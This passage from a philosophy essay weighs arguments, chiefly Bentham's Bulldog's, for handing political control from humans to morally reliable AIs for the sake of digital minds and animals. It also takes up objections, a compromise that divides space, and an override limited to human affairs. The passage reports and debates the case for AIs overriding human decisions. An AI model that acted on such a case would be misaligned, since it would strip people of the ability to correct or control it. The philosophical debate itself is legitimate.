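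Judgements about other people's freedom may be more relevant. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options as spectators. An overwhelming majority attached intrinsic value to freedom. Their role as spectators makes these answers look more like moral beliefs than tastes. A realist could count this agreement as some evidence that freedom has intrinsic value, though majorities have been wrong about morality before. For a follower of Street, what people value matters more directly, but only if it holds up when they examine it in light of their other values.

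None of this gives a value for h when others bear the cost, because a person's willingness to give up 17% of her own earnings to stay in charge doesn't show that she may give up the same share of someone else's.

### Billions of digital minds

Bentham's Bulldog argues that the cost to others could be enormous. He expects that nearly all future sentient beings will be digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers. His argument goes roughly like this:

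1. If digital minds are possible, there could be vastly more of them than humans.
2. Humans who stayed in control might badly neglect their interests, as humans have neglected animals.
3. AIs that reason well about morality would be more likely to take those interests seriously.
4. So handoff would, in expectation, greatly benefit at least billions of beings for every human it disenfranchised.
5. It is worth taking away one being's political say to benefit billions.
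6. So handoff is worthwhile even if disenfranchising humans is a real loss.

He cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, though he warns readers not to take it too literally. He supports the fifth step by asking us to imagine that disenfranchising one person would have prevented a war that wiped out a continent. He also argues that human control disenfranchises more beings than handoff would, because once digital minds greatly outnumber humans, humans can stay in charge only by denying those minds political rights.

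The estimate is so large that doubts about its details hardly affect the conclusion. Even with only a one-in-a-million chance that handoff would help, the expected number of beneficiaries would be a billion per human. A critic could fairly object that this reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny chance of a vast benefit. This objection is a good reason not to hand power to an AI whose judgement is in doubt, but it is weaker when everyone knows that the AI is correct and the digital minds already exist.

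But much of the value Bentham's Bulldog has in mind comes from creating new minds. He guesses that a future without handoff would have less than 1% of the value of the best one, and suggests that it might be good to fill space with as many happy digital minds as possible. If people used an override to leave distant galaxies empty, those minds would never exist. Many philosophers think nobody has a complaint about never having existed, and some think there is no moral reason to create extra happy people. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this last view but thinks many versions of it would still favour creating happy people who were psychologically continuous with existing ones.

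On such a view, l should mainly count harm to beings who will exist whatever people decide, or whom people would create and then mistreat. That harm could still be great, because people might spread factory farms across the galaxy or run computers full of suffering workers. But preventing it requires protecting those beings from people, a more modest aim than making the best use of the universe.

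### Dividing up space

Bentham's Bulldog also offers a compromise. Humans would have full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. He thinks most people care little about distant galaxies, which would take a very long time to reach, so they would give up little that mattered to them. People might still object if the AIs did something that horrified them, such as creating an immense population with lives barely worth living.

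This deal is a real concession to self-determination, because people would keep the final say where they live. But they would be disenfranchised everywhere else, as in Bales's galaxy example, and their control at home would depend on AIs with the resources of whole galaxies honoring it.

The compromise works less well for the hens. Bentham's Bulldog admits that it leaves room for serious moral errors nearby, but thinks this is worth accepting to get good values almost everywhere else. If only the total matters, he may be right, since the solar system is a tiny part of the universe. But a caged hen gains nothing from the happiness of digital minds in another galaxy. People who think each victim has her own complaint can't accept a border that leaves her with the people mistreating her.

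### Numbers and what people owe to others

Someone who believes in moral constraints can deny that benefiting billions justifies disenfranchising people. A surgeon may not take one patient's organs to save five others, and it isn't obvious that he may do so to save five billion. Suppose an AI with correct moral judgment could make digital minds slightly happier by taking over every human life and managing it for the digital minds' benefit. A constraint could forbid this even if the total benefit were enormous.

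Constraints also protect digital minds, however. If people create conscious workers and make them suffer, they are using those workers as means. An AI that stops them takes away a power they had no right to, much as abolition took away the power of slave owners. So a constraint is a good defence of people's say over their own lives but a poor one of their power over others. The example of the war also counts against an absolute constraint, since hardly anyone would let a continent perish to protect one person's vote.

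A different reply is that people owe others only a fair share. Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that each person's duty to help is limited to what she would have to do if everyone else did their part. Humanity might likewise owe digital minds a great deal without owing them everything. Dividing power strictly by numbers might leave humans with a quadrillionth of it, which is practically none.

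Federations often give small members more than a proportional share of power. Wyoming has as many seats in the United States Senate as California, which has over 60 times as many people. Digital minds add another reason not to go by numbers alone. If each copy of a program had a vote, a program could gain a million votes overnight by copying itself, and others could reasonably object. But a fair share for humans supports giving them a protected place in joint decisions and control of their own affairs, not a veto over everyone else's. To that extent, the reply agrees with the compromise over space.

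If it matters in itself that humans run their own lives, it presumably matters for any being that can run its own life. Humans who kept an override over the affairs of digital minds would then be dominating them, even with good intentions. This is a better objection to a universal human override than the number of digital minds affected, because it would apply even if there were fewer digital minds than humans.

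The self-determination of digital minds is also an objection to handing power to wise AIs. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving digital minds political rights, but that is different from such a handoff, because billions of digital voters might be selfish or foolish, as human voters can be. If a few very wise AIs ruled the digital minds for their own good, the digital minds would have the same complaint as humans. Respecting their self-determination would mean giving them an override over their own affairs.

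Self-determination is harder to apply to animals, since a hen can't vote or draft a law. She can still choose where to walk and when to nest, and a cage takes those choices away. Wild animals may have a stronger claim to self-determination. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue in *Zoopolis* (2011) that people should treat communities of wild animals as sovereign and mostly let them live in their own way. Bentham's Bulldog complains that humans would ignore an AI's advice to reduce wild animals' suffering. On Donaldson and Kymlicka's view, the AI would need a good reason to interfere with these animals on a large scale.

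### An override for human affairs

These replies suggest limiting the override to matters that mainly concern humans. People could block an AI's decisions about their religions, working hours or medical care, but not its protection of hens or digital minds. Mill's harm principle similarly protects a person's conduct from interference only when it doesn't harm others.

Limiting override in this way changes the break-even calculation. Suppose a mistaken use causes a total loss of 100, with 20 falling on outsiders and the rest on the people who chose it. An anti-paternalist would count only the 20, because people may impose losses on themselves. The limit on q then rises from about 0.105 to 10/(20 − 5), or about 0.67, so by this reckoning people should keep the override even if they are more likely than not to misuse it.

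Here, "outsiders" has to include some humans, such as the islanders and later generations, because an override limited to human affairs would still let a majority ruin them. It would be better to limit the override by who would be harmed than by species, though this would leave people with much less to decide together.

Many decisions are partly personal and partly affect others. What people eat for breakfast is a personal matter, but eating eggs from caged hens contributes to the hens' suffering. Running a program on a home computer also seems personal, but it isn't if the program is conscious and in pain. An AI could often separate the two parts of such a decision, for example by forbidding the cages and letting people choose between more expensive eggs and porridge.

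Somebody still has to settle the borderline cases. The AI could shrink the human domain whenever it found a new effect on others, and humans could declare that how they treat hens is their own affair. To prevent both, humans and representatives of the other beings affected could agree on the border in advance, with each side able to veto any change. People would then have an override that the AI couldn't argue away. But a mistake in the original border would be very hard to correct, and hens would suffer if the mistake was about them.
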